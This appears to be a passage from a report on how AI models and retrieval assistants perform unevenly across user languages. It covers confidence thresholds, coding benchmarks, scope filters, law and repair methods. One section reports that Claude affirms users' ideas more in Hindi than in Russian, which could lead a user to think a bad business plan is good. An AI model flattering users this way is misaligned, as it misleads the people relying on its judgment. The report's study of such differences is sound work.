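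gpt-6-luna's accuracy was 12 points lower in Swahili than in English, and its coverage was 23 points lower. The gap in coverage was larger because the model can pick the right option with a probability too low to reach the threshold for an automatic answer. If the probability drops from 0.95 to 0.85, for example, accuracy doesn't change, but the request falls below the threshold. Among correct answers, 72% reached the threshold in English, compared with 51% in Swahili.

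These figures show how much of the loss comes from lower accuracy:

coverage = accuracy × share of right answers handled + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers handled

The system handled about 14% of its wrong answers in English and 6% in Swahili. If Swahili accuracy rose to the English level of 78% and nothing else changed, coverage would be 0.78 × 0.51 + 0.22 × 0.06, or about 41%. That would recover only 5 of the 23 missing points. If Swahili were first given the English handling rates, raising its accuracy would then add about 7 points. Either way, most of the loss came from lower confidence.

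Yao and colleagues also made a comparison limited to requests that a system got right in both English and the other language. The English version reached the threshold more often, by an average of 11.2 points for gpt-6-luna, 11.7 for Microsoft-Decision-1 and 8.6 for Perplexity Decider. For gpt-6-luna, the difference ranged from 2 points in Japanese to 37 in Javanese.

A model that is less accurate in Swahili should usually be less confident there. A model is *well calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% probability are right. For gpt-6-luna, the standard measure of calibration showed no clear difference between English and any other language, although coverage differed by up to 32 points. So even if a model is well calibrated in every language, one threshold may not serve every language equally.

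Setting a separate threshold for each language did not close the coverage gap with English. The team chose the thresholds on half of the requests, aiming for errors in 5% of handled requests, and applied them to the other half. English coverage was still 17.3 to 18.9 percentage points above the average of the other languages. A lower threshold lets through more right answers but also more wrong ones, and most languages reached the error limit at lower coverage than English did.

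The thresholds were also unreliable, exceeding the 5% limit on new requests about half the time. A stricter method, which accepts a threshold only if the data give 90% confidence that it meets the limit, needs many more labelled requests. With 300 per language, it found an acceptable threshold in 63% of cases for Microsoft's system, 55% for Perplexity's and only 11% for gpt-6-luna.

Translating the requests into English with a language model worked better. The average gap on requests answered correctly in both versions fell to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. Swahili coverage rose from 36% to 58% with gpt-6-luna, from 41% to 72% with Microsoft-Decision-1 and from 48% to 76% with Perplexity Decider. Average accuracy outside English also rose, by 2 to 5 points.

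Khmer coverage after translation was still 14 to 17 points below English. The error rate on handled Swahili requests rose from 5.8% to 7.1% with gpt-6-luna and from 4.0% to 6.1% with Perplexity Decider. When each language again had its own threshold, set for 5% errors, English still led by 6.7 to 13.7 points.

The dataset may also have made translation look better than it is, because the requests were first written in English and translating them back could sometimes restore the original wording. About 18% of the translations matched the original English apart from punctuation, capitals and spacing. Excluding them hardly changed the result.

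A better check used 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages and translated into English by people. Among requests that a system got right in both languages, the English version reached the threshold more often, by 25.0 to 33.4 percentage points. So the gap isn't only a result of using translated requests for the non-English languages.

Translating the operator's side of the exchange was less useful. When the team translated the question and the option descriptions into the user's language, the gap grew from 8.3 to 18.1 points with gpt-6-luna and hardly changed with the other two systems. An operator's instructions in Swahili may therefore not help Swahili speakers.

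The study covers short requests with fixed options, so the sizes of these gaps may not apply to an assistant that writes answers from a manual. The same thing can happen with any cut-off, such as the one on similarity scores in the compressor example. The harm depends on what happens to requests below the cut-off. The user loses little if a Swahili-speaking colleague answers within a minute, but a lot if the request sits in a queue until Monday or the assistant just apologises.

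### How confident and how critical an answer sounds

An assistant can answer every question and still express different amounts of doubt in different languages. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a decision. The conversations came in equal numbers from three Claude models and from the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

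The researchers used Claude to label which of 339 values, such as honesty, encouragement or brevity, appeared in each conversation. They then summarised the values that tended to appear together as four scales. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so that the results wouldn't simply reflect what speakers of each language ask for.

| Scale | Languages with the strongest leanings |
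|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Deference in Arabic, caution in English |
| Warmth or rigour | Warmth in Hindi and Arabic, rigour in English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Depth in English, brevity in Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Candour in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |

Candour here means being open about uncertainty and mistakes, while execution means giving a polished, confident result. Claude's responses differed most between languages on this scale and on the one between warmth and rigour. Claude was more likely to affirm the user's ideas in Hindi, and more likely to challenge assumptions and ask for evidence in Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

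The research covered subjective tasks and compared different users' conversations, not parallel questions, so it doesn't show that Claude is more often wrong in Indonesian or that it hides doubts about facts there. The four scales capture only about 15% of the variation between conversations. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* adds that candour and execution could appear in the same conversation, so a lean towards one doesn't imply the other was missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models studied, assigned the labels. Anthropic checked them on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but couldn't rule out that the labelling model treated some languages differently.

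Anthropic doesn't know what causes these differences. They may come from the amount or type of training text in each language, or from different conversational norms. Some may be desirable, since polite criticism may need different wording in Hindi than in Russian. But a difference is hard to justify as politeness if it leads the Hindi speaker to think that a bad plan is good.

Zhang and colleagues found that the share of Gemini's stereotyped completions with a neutral tone rose from 19.8% in English to 40.1% in Swahili. They suggest that Gemini writes more blandly in Swahili because it is less competent in the language. The judge may also have missed the tone of some Swahili completions, since it was 8 points less accurate in Swahili than in English at identifying signs of stress in social media posts.

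To measure hedging on factual questions, graders can mark whether each answer states the fact plainly, gives a specific reservation (such as "check which edition of the manual applies") or adds only a general warning (such as "consult a professional"). They should tally right and wrong answers separately, because a reservation is useful mainly if it appears more often on wrong answers. Suppose an assistant is 90% accurate in both English and Indonesian and hedges 10% of its right answers in each. If it hedges 60% of its wrong answers in English but only 15% in Indonesian, people writing in Indonesian get much less warning about which answers to check.

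## Whether limiting an assistant to technical questions removes the unfairness

An assistant can overpraise a business plan in Hindi or complete a sentence with a stereotype in Swahili only if it accepts such requests. An assistant limited to technical questions about compressors would normally decline them. Its operator might conclude that it can't treat anyone unfairly and doesn't need testing in several languages.

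### The case for a technical-only assistant

According to one argument, an assistant that answers only technical questions treats everyone alike, because unfair treatment requires either information about who users are, such as their race or religion, or a contested subject on which the assistant can take sides. A question about a machine's service interval involves neither. The manual gives one figure, 500 operating hours, which is right for everyone. If the assistant gets it wrong, that is an ordinary error that could happen to any user, and an engineer can detect it by checking the manual.

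The best evidence for this comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, in which Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for court staff who review debt-collection cases in Los Angeles. In most of these cases the defendant never responds, and the creditor asks to win by default. The assistant searches the case files, extracts quotes and recommends a finding on whether the creditor has met each of seven requirements, such as documenting the date of the last payment.

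To test for bias, the team made eight versions of the files for each of 155 cases, replacing the defendant's name throughout with one that suggested an Asian, Black, Hispanic or White man or woman. The largest difference in average accuracy between any two groups was 0.76 percentage points. With seven requirements per case, that is about 8 decisions out of 1,085.

The team also ran an equivalence test on each of the seven comparisons, and all seven passed. Two groups pass only if the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen limit, here 2 points in either direction. This is stricter than an ordinary significance test, which can easily miss a difference when the study is small.

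Worledge and colleagues suggest that factual requirements and recommendations based on quotes leave less room for bias. This is plausible, but they didn't run the same test on a subjective task, so they can't show that the factual task made the difference. They also didn't vary addresses or spending patterns, which can suggest race or income too. Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If the assistant wrongly approves a creditor's evidence, the defendant may lose money, whereas wrongly rejecting it helps the defendant. Two groups could have the same number of errors but different proportions of each kind.

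### Why a question's language is different from a name

This experiment varied the names in the documents, not the language of the questions. The developers had written the assistant's questions in advance and used the same ones in every version. The defendants didn't use the assistant. The results are good evidence that it treated the people in its documents alike, but the experiment didn't test how well it would serve people who ask questions in different languages.

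Even a technical question carries information about the user, because it is written in some language. A model can check whether a complaint gives a payment date without using the defendant's name, but it can't understand a Hindi question without processing the Hindi. The language can affect the answer even if the assistant infers nothing about the user from it. If the retriever gives the right page a lower score because the question is in Hindi, the technician gets a worse answer.

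Treatment can be unfair without involving personal information or a contested subject. A shop with steps at its entrance keeps out people in wheelchairs, even if the owner doesn't know who they are and sells nothing controversial. A *quality-of-service harm* occurs when a system works worse for one group of users than for another, whether or not it says anything offensive. This differs from *stereotyping*, which is attributing characteristics to people based on their group.

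Limiting an assistant to technical questions does reduce stereotyping, because it leaves far fewer opportunities for it than a general chatbot has. For example, the assistant would decline to complete "A Black person is known for", which a general chatbot might complete with an insult. Some risk remains, since a programmer might ask for a list of invented employees with names and job titles, and the model could give all the senior jobs to men.

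A quality-of-service harm can occur with any question, including a technical one such as "How often does this compressor need service?" Limiting an assistant to technical questions would reduce the harm only if its accuracy varied less across languages on those questions than on others.

### Language gaps in programming

Programming is a good subject for checking this because it is highly technical. Researchers can also run the code to see whether it works, so uneven grading between languages is much less of a problem.

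Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*, gave models programming problems written in English, Japanese and Chinese, with five runs of each. The problems came from AtCoder and LeetCode, which are programming contest sites, and from BigCodeBench, whose tasks are closer to everyday programming. The study subtracted each model's accuracy in its worst language from its accuracy in its best. The table gives the median of these gaps in percentage points for three open and three closed models. The study counts DeepSeek-V3.2 as closed, although its weights are public.

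| Collection | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| LeetCode | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| BigCodeBench | 3.6 | 11.5 |

Subtracting the worst score from the best exaggerates the gap, because the result can't be negative and chance alone would produce a positive figure. Some of the test sets are also small. The 15.6-point gap for closed models on LeetCode comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, which solved 28 of 32 hard problems in English and 23 in Japanese.

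Models did not always do best in English. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 63.5% of the hardest AtCoder problems in Japanese and 50.3% in English. AtCoder publishes its problems in Japanese and English, LeetCode publishes in English and Chinese, and models tended to do best in the languages each site used.

One likely reason is that the published problems, and perhaps their solutions, were in the models' training data. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 80% of one set of AtCoder problems in the official English version, but only 42% to 55% when given English machine translations of the Japanese or Chinese version. The translations may have lost important details, or the model may have recognised the official wording. If it recognised the wording, part of the measured gap reflects familiarity with particular texts more than ability in a language. But technicians and programmers also benefit when a model has been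 trained on their exact problem, which is more likely in a language with plenty of technical text.

The team also machine-translated the AtCoder problems into five languages with less text online, but didn't have native speakers check the translations. On the easiest problems, GPT-4o's accuracy was 92.6% in English, 77.2% in Slovak, 34.9% in Norwegian and 23.3% in Bulgarian. Poor translation can't be the main reason for GPT-4o's low Bulgarian score, because DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 93.1% of the same Bulgarian problems, close to its 94.7% in English.

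GPT-4o may not have misunderstood the Bulgarian either. Its Bulgarian score was roughly a fifth to a quarter of its English score at every level of difficulty, and misunderstanding would probably have lowered the score more on harder problems. Perhaps most of its Bulgarian answers had a formatting fault. Bulgarian users would have the same trouble if GPT-4o left out part of the program, but not if the researchers' software failed to extract the code.

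In *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026) had native speakers correct every translation. They gave three older models 230 tasks in Python and 230 in Java, and ran each task ten times. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed all their tests.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
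| GPT-4o mini, Python | 23.4 | 30.0 | 22.4 | 24.1 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Python | 26.9 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.5, Python | 25.1 | 31.0 | 25.3 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, Java | 32.8 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 32.3 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Java | 26.4 | 26.8 | 25.7 | 26.8 | 28.4 |
| Claude 3.5, Java | 37.1 | 32.3 | 17.9 | 35.0 | 37.3 |

English was significantly better in 7 of the 24 comparisons and significantly worse in 4, and the other 13 showed no clear difference. The number of significant differences may be too high, because the significance test seems to treat ten runs of one task as ten separate tasks. The advantage of Chinese in Python did not reappear when the models wrote whole classes, which are larger units of code.

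The exception is Claude 3.5, whose Java programs passed less than half as often with Hindi prompts as with English ones. 34% of the Hindi-prompted programs compiled, compared with 49% of the English-prompted ones, and those that compiled also passed less often. GPT-4o mini had no such problem on the same Hindi prompts, so neither the translation nor the subject can fully explain the gap. An operator who knew only that most gaps in this table are small would miss this one.

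Code also contains ordinary language, such as comments. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 12,500 comments that five small open models wrote to explain code in English, Dutch, Greek, Polish and Chinese. Language errors were up to 15.1 times as frequent in the other languages as in English, while errors in meaning increased only moderately. So technical content may protect the meaning of an answer more than its wording.

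These studies show that limiting an assistant to technical questions doesn't reliably remove the accuracy gap between languages. They can't show whether it makes the gap smaller, because none of them tested the same models on non-technical questions. The models they tested are no longer among the strongest, and newer ones may have smaller gaps.

GitHub's Copilot Chat, a widely used commercial product, is consistent with this. According to its *Application card*, the assistant is for coding questions only, its primary supported language is English, and users "may notice differing performance" in other languages. Two features, one that summarises proposed code changes and one that writes short descriptions of saved changes, support only English.

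The card lists "hate and unfairness" among the safety tests but gives no accuracy figures for different languages. Tests for hateful content can detect stereotyping and insults, but they wouldn't reveal that correct-looking code fails more often for people who write in Hindi. An operator can therefore do well on a fairness test without measuring quality-of-service harm.

### A farm machinery manual in three languages

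The most encouraging evidence comes from *Agri-Query* (Gun and Oksanen, 2025), which tested models on a document much like the compressor manual. It used the 165-page manual for a fertiliser spreader, which the manufacturer publishes in English, French and German, and 108 questions, such as how often to replace a particular seal. With a retriever that combined keywords and embeddings, most models were about as accurate with the French and German manuals as with the English one. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Qwen 2.5 7B both scored above 85% with all three.

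In Gun and Oksanen's test, every question was in English, and only the language of the manual changed. The test therefore doesn't represent a German speaker asking in German about an English manual. Gun and Oksanen acknowledge that it doesn't fully represent people who ask in their own language.

A drop in retrieval could also show only partly in the accuracy figures. The manual contains no answer to half of the questions, and the assistant gets these right by reporting that it found nothing. If a search of the French manual misses more passages, accuracy falls only on the other 54 questions, so a 10-point drop on those would lower the overall score by 5 points. The study also relied on a single run and an LLM judge that nobody had checked against human graders.

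The result is still useful evidence that an assistant can connect a question in one major European language to a manual in another. But this success seems to come from a good multilingual retriever rather than from the technical subject, since a weaker retriever could produce a large accuracy gap between languages on the same subject.

### How a narrow scope can make things worse

An operator who limits an assistant to technical questions often limits its sources too. If there is no Hindi manual, a general assistant might find a Hindi page from an Indian trade school, while a compressor manufacturer's assistant can search only the manufacturer's English documents. This limit keeps out pages that may be wrong, but it also makes every answer to a Hindi question depend on how well the assistant works between Hindi and English.

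Some users avoid the problem by writing in English. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that an Italian engineering company built to search three English railway specifications. The engineers chose to ask questions in English instead of their native language, to avoid the risks of translation. That is reasonable for people who already work with English specifications every day. Even so, some of the 665 question-and-answer pairs they wrote for training mixed English with their own language.

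A language audit of an assistant limited to technical questions might find no accuracy gap between languages because everyone writes in English. Users who speak English as a second language still have to phrase precise questions in it, and colleagues with weaker English may not use the assistant at all.

A narrow scope can also encourage the operator to choose a small model. The railway assistant used one with 7 billion parameters because it had to run on the company's own computers. Other operators may decide that a small model is enough for a simple job, but small models often have larger gaps in accuracy between languages.

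The most direct risk comes from the scope filter, because a general assistant doesn't need one. The railway assistant's filter rejects a question if it isn't similar enough to the passages the retriever finds. The assistant in *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026), which supports scientists who submit protein structures to a public database, uses a language model to classify each message as on-topic or off-topic before the search begins.

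A filter based on similarity scores could easily reject too many Hindi questions, because their scores are often lower. A filter that uses a model to classify questions depends on how well that model understands Hindi. Testers of the railway assistant's first version reported that it wrongly showed its rejection message, even though they asked in English.

The software company ServiceNow's *Text-to-Text SLM Model Card* from November 2024 describes a small model that supports the company's safety filter, Now Assist Guardian. The card lists English as the primary language and says that accuracy in other languages "is not guaranteed".

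None of these three sources measured rejections by language, so it is still only a hypothesis that scope filters reject more valid questions in languages other than English. Operators can test it with little effort by running parallel questions that are clearly within scope through the filter in each language. Suppose the filter wrongly rejects 2% of valid questions in English and 8% in Hindi, including 1% that it rejects in both. By the sample-size formula for a paired test, about 170 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting that 6-point gap. No one has to grade any answers, because the filter's log shows which questions it rejected.

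The tester should also include questions that are clearly out of scope. A filter that accepts everything in Hindi would never reject a valid question, but it would also let through the requests for opinions that the operator wanted to block. The assistant would then be limited to technical questions in English but not in Hindi, and even the protection against stereotyping would be weaker for Hindi speakers.

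### When a gap is unfair

A gap in accuracy isn't necessarily an injustice. An assistant that is right 85% of the time in English and 77% in Hindi may still leave Hindi speakers better off than they would be without it. Withdrawing the Hindi service would close the gap, but it would deprive Hindi speakers of a useful tool without benefiting English speakers.

This defence depends on what the assistant replaced. If the company closed its Hindi telephone line when it launched the assistant, the assistant can only be fairly compared with the person who used to answer the phone. The defence also depends on whether users can check the answers. An 8-point gap may be only a nuisance to a bilingual engineer who can check an answer against the English manual in a minute, but a technician who can't read English can't do that.

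The harm a wrong answer can do also matters. Servicing a compressor too early wastes some oil, but if an answer leaves out the instruction to release the pressure, someone can be injured. An operator could reasonably accept lower accuracy in Hindi on questions about spare parts while passing every Hindi question about pressure to a person.

Gaps are harder to excuse when they are easy to avoid. An operator can delete an outdated Hindi translation in minutes, but most companies can't develop a good model for Santali. Some gaps, however, seem unavoidable only because of an earlier decision. An operator who tested only in English could have picked the worse of the two embedding models that Amiraz and colleagues compared, and then assumed that nothing could be done about the gap.

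Telling users about a gap is of limited help. GitHub's notice lets bilingual programmers know they may do better in English, which spares them some trial and error. But it doesn't specify which languages do worse or by how much, and someone who knows no English can't act on it. A notice in Hindi that gives the measured accuracy and a phone number would be more useful. Disclosure is also a weak excuse for a fault that the operator could fix at little cost.

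The hardest disagreement is over how to divide a limited budget. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 questions a year in English and 2,000 in Hindi. For the same money, the operator could raise accuracy by 1 point in English, which would prevent 1,000 errors, or by 10 points in Hindi, which would prevent 200. Someone who thinks every error counts equally would improve English, while someone who thinks the worst-served users have a stronger claim might choose Hindi, especially if the English service is already good.

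Both positions are defensible, but the simple count has two flaws. There may be only 2,000 Hindi questions because people have given up on the assistant. The count also leaves out the fact that the operator saves money by testing only in English, while the users suffer the errors. In many workplaces, their employer chose the assistant for them. A sensible compromise is to bring every language on offer up to a minimum standard first, then spend the rest of the budget where it prevents the most errors.

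Accuracy gaps that vary in direction are less concerning than ones that always disadvantage the same people, because a group that gets worse answers from most assistants on most subjects can't count on getting better ones by switching assistants or subjects. In the tests by Afrin and colleagues, the direction varied: Chinese speakers did better than English speakers in Python and sometimes worse in Java.

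### What EU and US law covers

The law gives language less protection than race or sex, so a gap can be unfair without being illegal.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language, but it mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, rather than private companies. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 applies to companies as employers and as sellers of goods and services, but it covers racial and ethnic origin, not language as such. A rule that looks neutral can still be unlawful under the directive if it puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the company can show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

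To claim ethnic discrimination under EU law, users who get worse answers in their language would have to link that language to an ethnic group. The EU's Court of Justice has treated a common language as one sign of ethnic origin, but in 2017 it ruled that a single criterion, in that case country of birth, isn't enough to determine it. The link would be easier to establish for Romani than for Spanish, which people of many ethnic origins speak.

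Product law can be stricter than discrimination law. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires instructions in the official language of the country where the machine is sold. Maintenance instructions that only the manufacturer's own specialists will use are an exception, and may be in a single EU language they understand. Technicians who rely on an assistant for maintenance may be the ones whose documents exist only in English.

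In the United States, federal civil rights law covers national origin but doesn't list language separately. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act that a school district receiving federal money had to help Chinese-speaking students who couldn't follow lessons in English. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), which concerned an English-only driving test, it ruled that private individuals can't sue under Title VI over unintentional effects, and a language gap in an assistant will usually be unintentional.

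Federal policy has since moved further from language rights. In March 2025, a presidential order made English the official language and revoked an earlier order on access for people with limited English. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the ban on unintentional discriminatory effects from its Title VI rules. Employment law still allows claims over such effects, so a worker might have a case if an employer required everyone to use an assistant that worked badly in some languages. The worker would probably have to show a disadvantage tied to national origin, because courts have often declined to treat language alone as equivalent to it.

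Some states go further, including California, whose Unruh Civil Rights Act bars businesses from discriminating by primary language. But the Act doesn't require them to offer services in languages other than English unless another law does. It is also clearer about refusing to serve someone than about unintentionally serving them worse, so how it applies to an assistant that accepts questions in Hindi but answers them badly is uncertain.

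### When the claim would hold

An operator could truthfully say that a technical-only assistant treats English and Hindi users alike only after testing it. The tests would have to cover the whole product, including its filters and documents, because even a strong language model can't answer a question that a filter has rejected. They should count unanswered questions and incomplete answers as well as wrong answers. The assistant would also need to meet the minimum standard in both languages.

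The equivalence test in the court study is a good model for this. Comparing languages takes more questions than the study's 155 cases might suggest, because changing a name probably alters few answers, while changing the language often alters many. Suppose an assistant answers 17% of questions correctly in only one of English and Hindi, as in the earlier 400-question example, but its true overall accuracy is the same in both. The operator would need about 580 parallel questions for an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of more than 5 percentage points, and about 3,600 to rule out one of more than 2 points.

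The operator would also need to test the assistant on questions that Hindi-speaking technicians actually ask, because parallel questions can't show whether the document store covers those technicians' machines.

The claim would then hold for those two languages, that version of the assistant and those kinds of questions. Extending it to Tamil or to Hindi in Latin letters would require another test. For untested languages, the operator can claim only that a narrow scope gives the assistant fewer opportunities to stereotype people, and only if the scope filter works in those languages.

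## Repairing a gap and checking that it stays closed

An operator whose assistant fails a language test can translate the questions, the retrieved passages or the whole document store. The operator can also search in two languages, use a stronger model, or pass some questions to a person. Each repair fixes a different fault, so the operator should diagnose the gap first. In the compressor example, most of the gap came from retrieval, so a stronger model would close little of it because it still wouldn't receive the right page.

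| Fault | Repair to try first | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi questions miss the English page | Translate the question, or search in both languages | One short translation per question |
| The model misreads passages in other languages | Translate the retrieved passages | About five passages per question |
| An old translation contradicts the manual | Correct or delete it | None per question |
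| The page arrives, but the Hindi answer is wrong | Use a stronger model | A higher price per answer |
| No document has the answer | Add a source, or hand over to a person | Staff time |

Wang and colleagues gained only a point or two by retraining the reranker with LAURA. Steering a model's activations requires an open model.

### Translating the question

The assistant translates the Hindi question into English, searches with the translation, and gives the model the English passages together with the original question. Translating takes little compute because questions are short, but the search can't start until the translation is ready.

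A mistranslated name can make a search return the wrong pages. In *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task*, Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2025) give the example of a Spanish question about who wrote variations on "Campanita del lugar", a children's song. The answer was Mozart, but Google Translate turned the title into "Tinkerbell of the Place", and the search returned pages about Peter Pan's fairy and "Jingle Bells".

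A workshop's own word for a drain valve could be mistranslated in the same way. A glossary of part names helps, as does a rule that copies model numbers and figures unchanged. The translation may also lose a negation, so that "Can I run it without the filter?" becomes "Can I run it with the filter?" A search may return the same page for both questions, but their answers are opposite, so the model should also receive the original question.

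Translation helps most when the retriever handles a language badly and the answer is in English. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* tested it on MKQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with Wikipedia as the document store. The English edition had the page with the answer for about 73% of the questions, and no other edition had it for more than 1.4%. When the researchers translated Korean questions into English, the right page appeared among the top 50 results for 24.8% of them, up from 15.6%.

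The study scored each answer from 0 to 100 by the share of the reference answer's three-character sequences it contained. With Qwen3-235B, translating the question into English raised the score from 40.7 to 60.5 in Thai but lowered it from 63.8 to 60.7 in German, so an operator should turn translation on only for languages in which it helps. Yao and colleagues found that translation can also even out coverage across languages if the confidence check uses the English version.

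### Translating the retrieved passages

Ranaldi and colleagues propose CrossRAG, which translates the evidence instead of the question. It searches Wikipedia in many languages with the original question, translates the five best passages into English and has the model answer in the user's language. Translating five passages takes more computation than translating one question, and the user has to wait while it happens.

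Ranaldi and colleagues used three sets of questions (MKQA, MLQA and XOR-TyDi QA), each in 7 to 12 languages. Between them, the sets included Arabic, Finnish, Hindi and Telugu. Translation raised the share of responses that contained the right answer by an average of 3.5 points for GPT-4o, 2.9 for Llama 3 8B and 2.2 for Command-R, compared with the same search without it. In lower-resource languages, the gains were 3.7, 4.1 and 5.0 points, respectively.

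These figures are approximate. Command-R's average gain is smaller than its gain in either of the two language groups being averaged. All three models date from 2024. Replacing Google Translate with GPT-4o, which translated better, added another 1.3 to 3.5 points.

CrossRAG would not help the compressor assistant, because its passages are already in English. It suits a document store that holds manuals in several languages, such as Japanese and German. Its typical failure is a translation that changes a figure or drops a "not". The model then repeats the error and cites the original page, which is correct. Software should at least check that the numbers in each translation match the original.

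### Searching in two languages and merging the results

The assistant can also search once with the Hindi question and once with its English translation, then merge the two lists. A common method, *reciprocal rank fusion*, adds up a score for each passage over the lists in which it appears:

score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

Suppose the right page ranks 12th in the Hindi search and first in the English search. A Hindi brochure ranks first in the Hindi search and doesn't appear in the English one. The page scores 1/72 + 1/61, or about 0.030, and the brochure scores 1/61, or about 0.016, so the page ranks above the brochure in the combined results.

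The method can also rank a good result too low. A passage that ranks 20th in both lists scores 0.025 and beats one that ranks first in only one list. If the translation is wrong and only the Hindi search finds the right passage, merging may push that passage below the cut-off. The Hindi search can run during translation, so merging adds little delay beyond that of query translation alone.

*Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* introduced DELTA in January 2026, a method that combines the question's original language and English in a single query. Language models translate the question into English and generate likely page titles in both languages, alternative names and a hint about the region. DELTA joins these to the original question and repeats some parts to give them more weight. It repeats the original wording if the question seems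 tied to a particular culture, and the English translation if it doesn't.

The researchers compared the methods on MKQA questions in English, Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean, Spanish and Thai. The table's averages exclude English because the published averages include it for every method except query translation.

| Method | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
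| Original question | 48.6 | 41.7 | 43.3 |
| CrossRAG | 47.0 | 42.6 | 49.4 |
| Question translated into English | 58.8 | 52.8 | 55.3 |
| DELTA | 62.7 | 56.2 | 58.0 |

DELTA scored 2.7 to 3.9 points higher than plain query translation, while CrossRAG scored 6 to 12 points lower and clearly helped only one of the three models. Ranaldi and colleagues, however, found CrossRAG more accurate than query translation. With GPT-4o on MKQA, CrossRAG got 60.4% of questions right, compared with 46.5% for query translation. One likely reason for the different results is that they searched only English Wikipedia with the translated questions, while CrossRAG searched every language. The retrievers, translators and scoring methods also differed. Neither study establishes which method is better, so an operator should try both on its own documents.

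DELTA's scores are also surprisingly even. With Qwen3-235B, they ranged from 62.4 to 63.3 across all seven languages, while scores for the original questions ranged from 37.5 to 63.8. Perhaps the partly English query led the model to answer in English and the scoring accepted this. Anyone who tries DELTA should check that the answers are still in the user's language.

DELTA lowered scores on English questions by 0.9 to 6.2 points, probably because the fused query mostly repeats itself. The assistant should therefore skip DELTA for English questions. The published delays make DELTA look faster than an ordinary search, but they probably leave out the extra model calls it needs to build the query.

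### Translating the whole document store

If the operator translates the manual in advance, users don't have to wait for a translation, and the retriever and model can work entirely in Hindi. Technicians also get a page they can check for themselves. Checking the translation takes the most work. Oksanen (2026) notes in *INVAR-Agri* that software can translate a manual within hours, but that a manual in 20 languages may need 20 reviewers, each of whom knows the machine and one of the languages.

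Oksanen tested whether software could help an expert who reads only English. The test used 5,332 errors planted in published translations of two farm machinery manuals in 24 languages. For example, a service interval of 30 hours became 300, "must" became "should", or a "not" disappeared.

One method translated each passage back into English and compared it with the English manual. The other had a model read the English and the translation together and report any difference. Both used the same small model, EuroLLM-1.7B, with and without training on ten other manuals from the same manufacturer. The table shows the percentage of errors that each method found.

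| Planted error | Back-translation, no extra training | Back-translation, trained | Direct checker, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 97 | 93 | 85 |
| Changed unit | 100 | 88 | 62 |
| Opposite word | 70 | 60 | 93 |
| Weakened "must" | 94 | 30 | 96 |
| Removed negation | 85 | 66 | 98 |

Training made back-translation worse at revealing errors because the model learned what manuals usually contain. In one Estonian passage, Oksanen had weakened "must" to "should" in an instruction to collect used oil. The trained model translated the passage back into English with "must", which hid the error. Its translation quality scores had gone up, so an operator who looked only at those would have picked the less safe tool.

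The direct checker missed every case in which Nm, a unit of torque, became N. It also caught only 4% to 55% of numbers that had become ten times smaller, such as 50 hours instead of 500. A simple rule that compares numbers and units caught all of these errors. Together, the rule and the checker found 97% of the errors in the table and flagged 4% of unaltered passages. The rule also raised many false alarms over harmless changes, such as a different thousands separator.

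Planted errors can't show how often real translations are wrong. Oksanen examined 20 of the checker's alerts on unaltered Finnish text and found one real difference, a missing "whenever possible". Among 20 passages without an alert, one had an added word. Neither difference was as serious as a wrong interval. Published manuals can therefore disagree with the English version, but this check was too small to show how often. When they do disagree, the error may be in the English, which may itself be a translation. Oksanen concludes that a checker might direct reviewers' attention but can't replace them.

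Every new edition of the English manual requires new translations, or Hindi speakers may keep getting the old interval.

### Using a stronger model or handing over to a person

An operator can use a small, cheap model for most questions and send those in languages it handles poorly to a stronger model. This makes sense if the system retrieves the right page and the small model still answers badly, since small models often lose the most accuracy outside English. If 3% of questions go to a model that costs ten times as much per question, the total bill rises by 27%. Users who write in those languages may also wait longer for answers.

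Language detection is the weak point, because it may mistake Hindi written in Latin letters for English and send the question to the small model. Even a stronger model may not close the gap. *NaijaFacts* (2026) asked six frontier models questions about Nigeria, 100 in each language. Accuracy was lower in Nigerian Pidgin than in English, lower still in Hausa and Igbo, and lowest in Yoruba.

Handing the question to a person is the safest repair when it concerns pressure or electricity, or when no document answers it. The assistant should pass on the original question, any translation and the passages it found, so that the user doesn't have to start again. If an assistant gets 2,000 Hindi questions a year and hands over 30% of them, handling those at six minutes each takes 60 hours.

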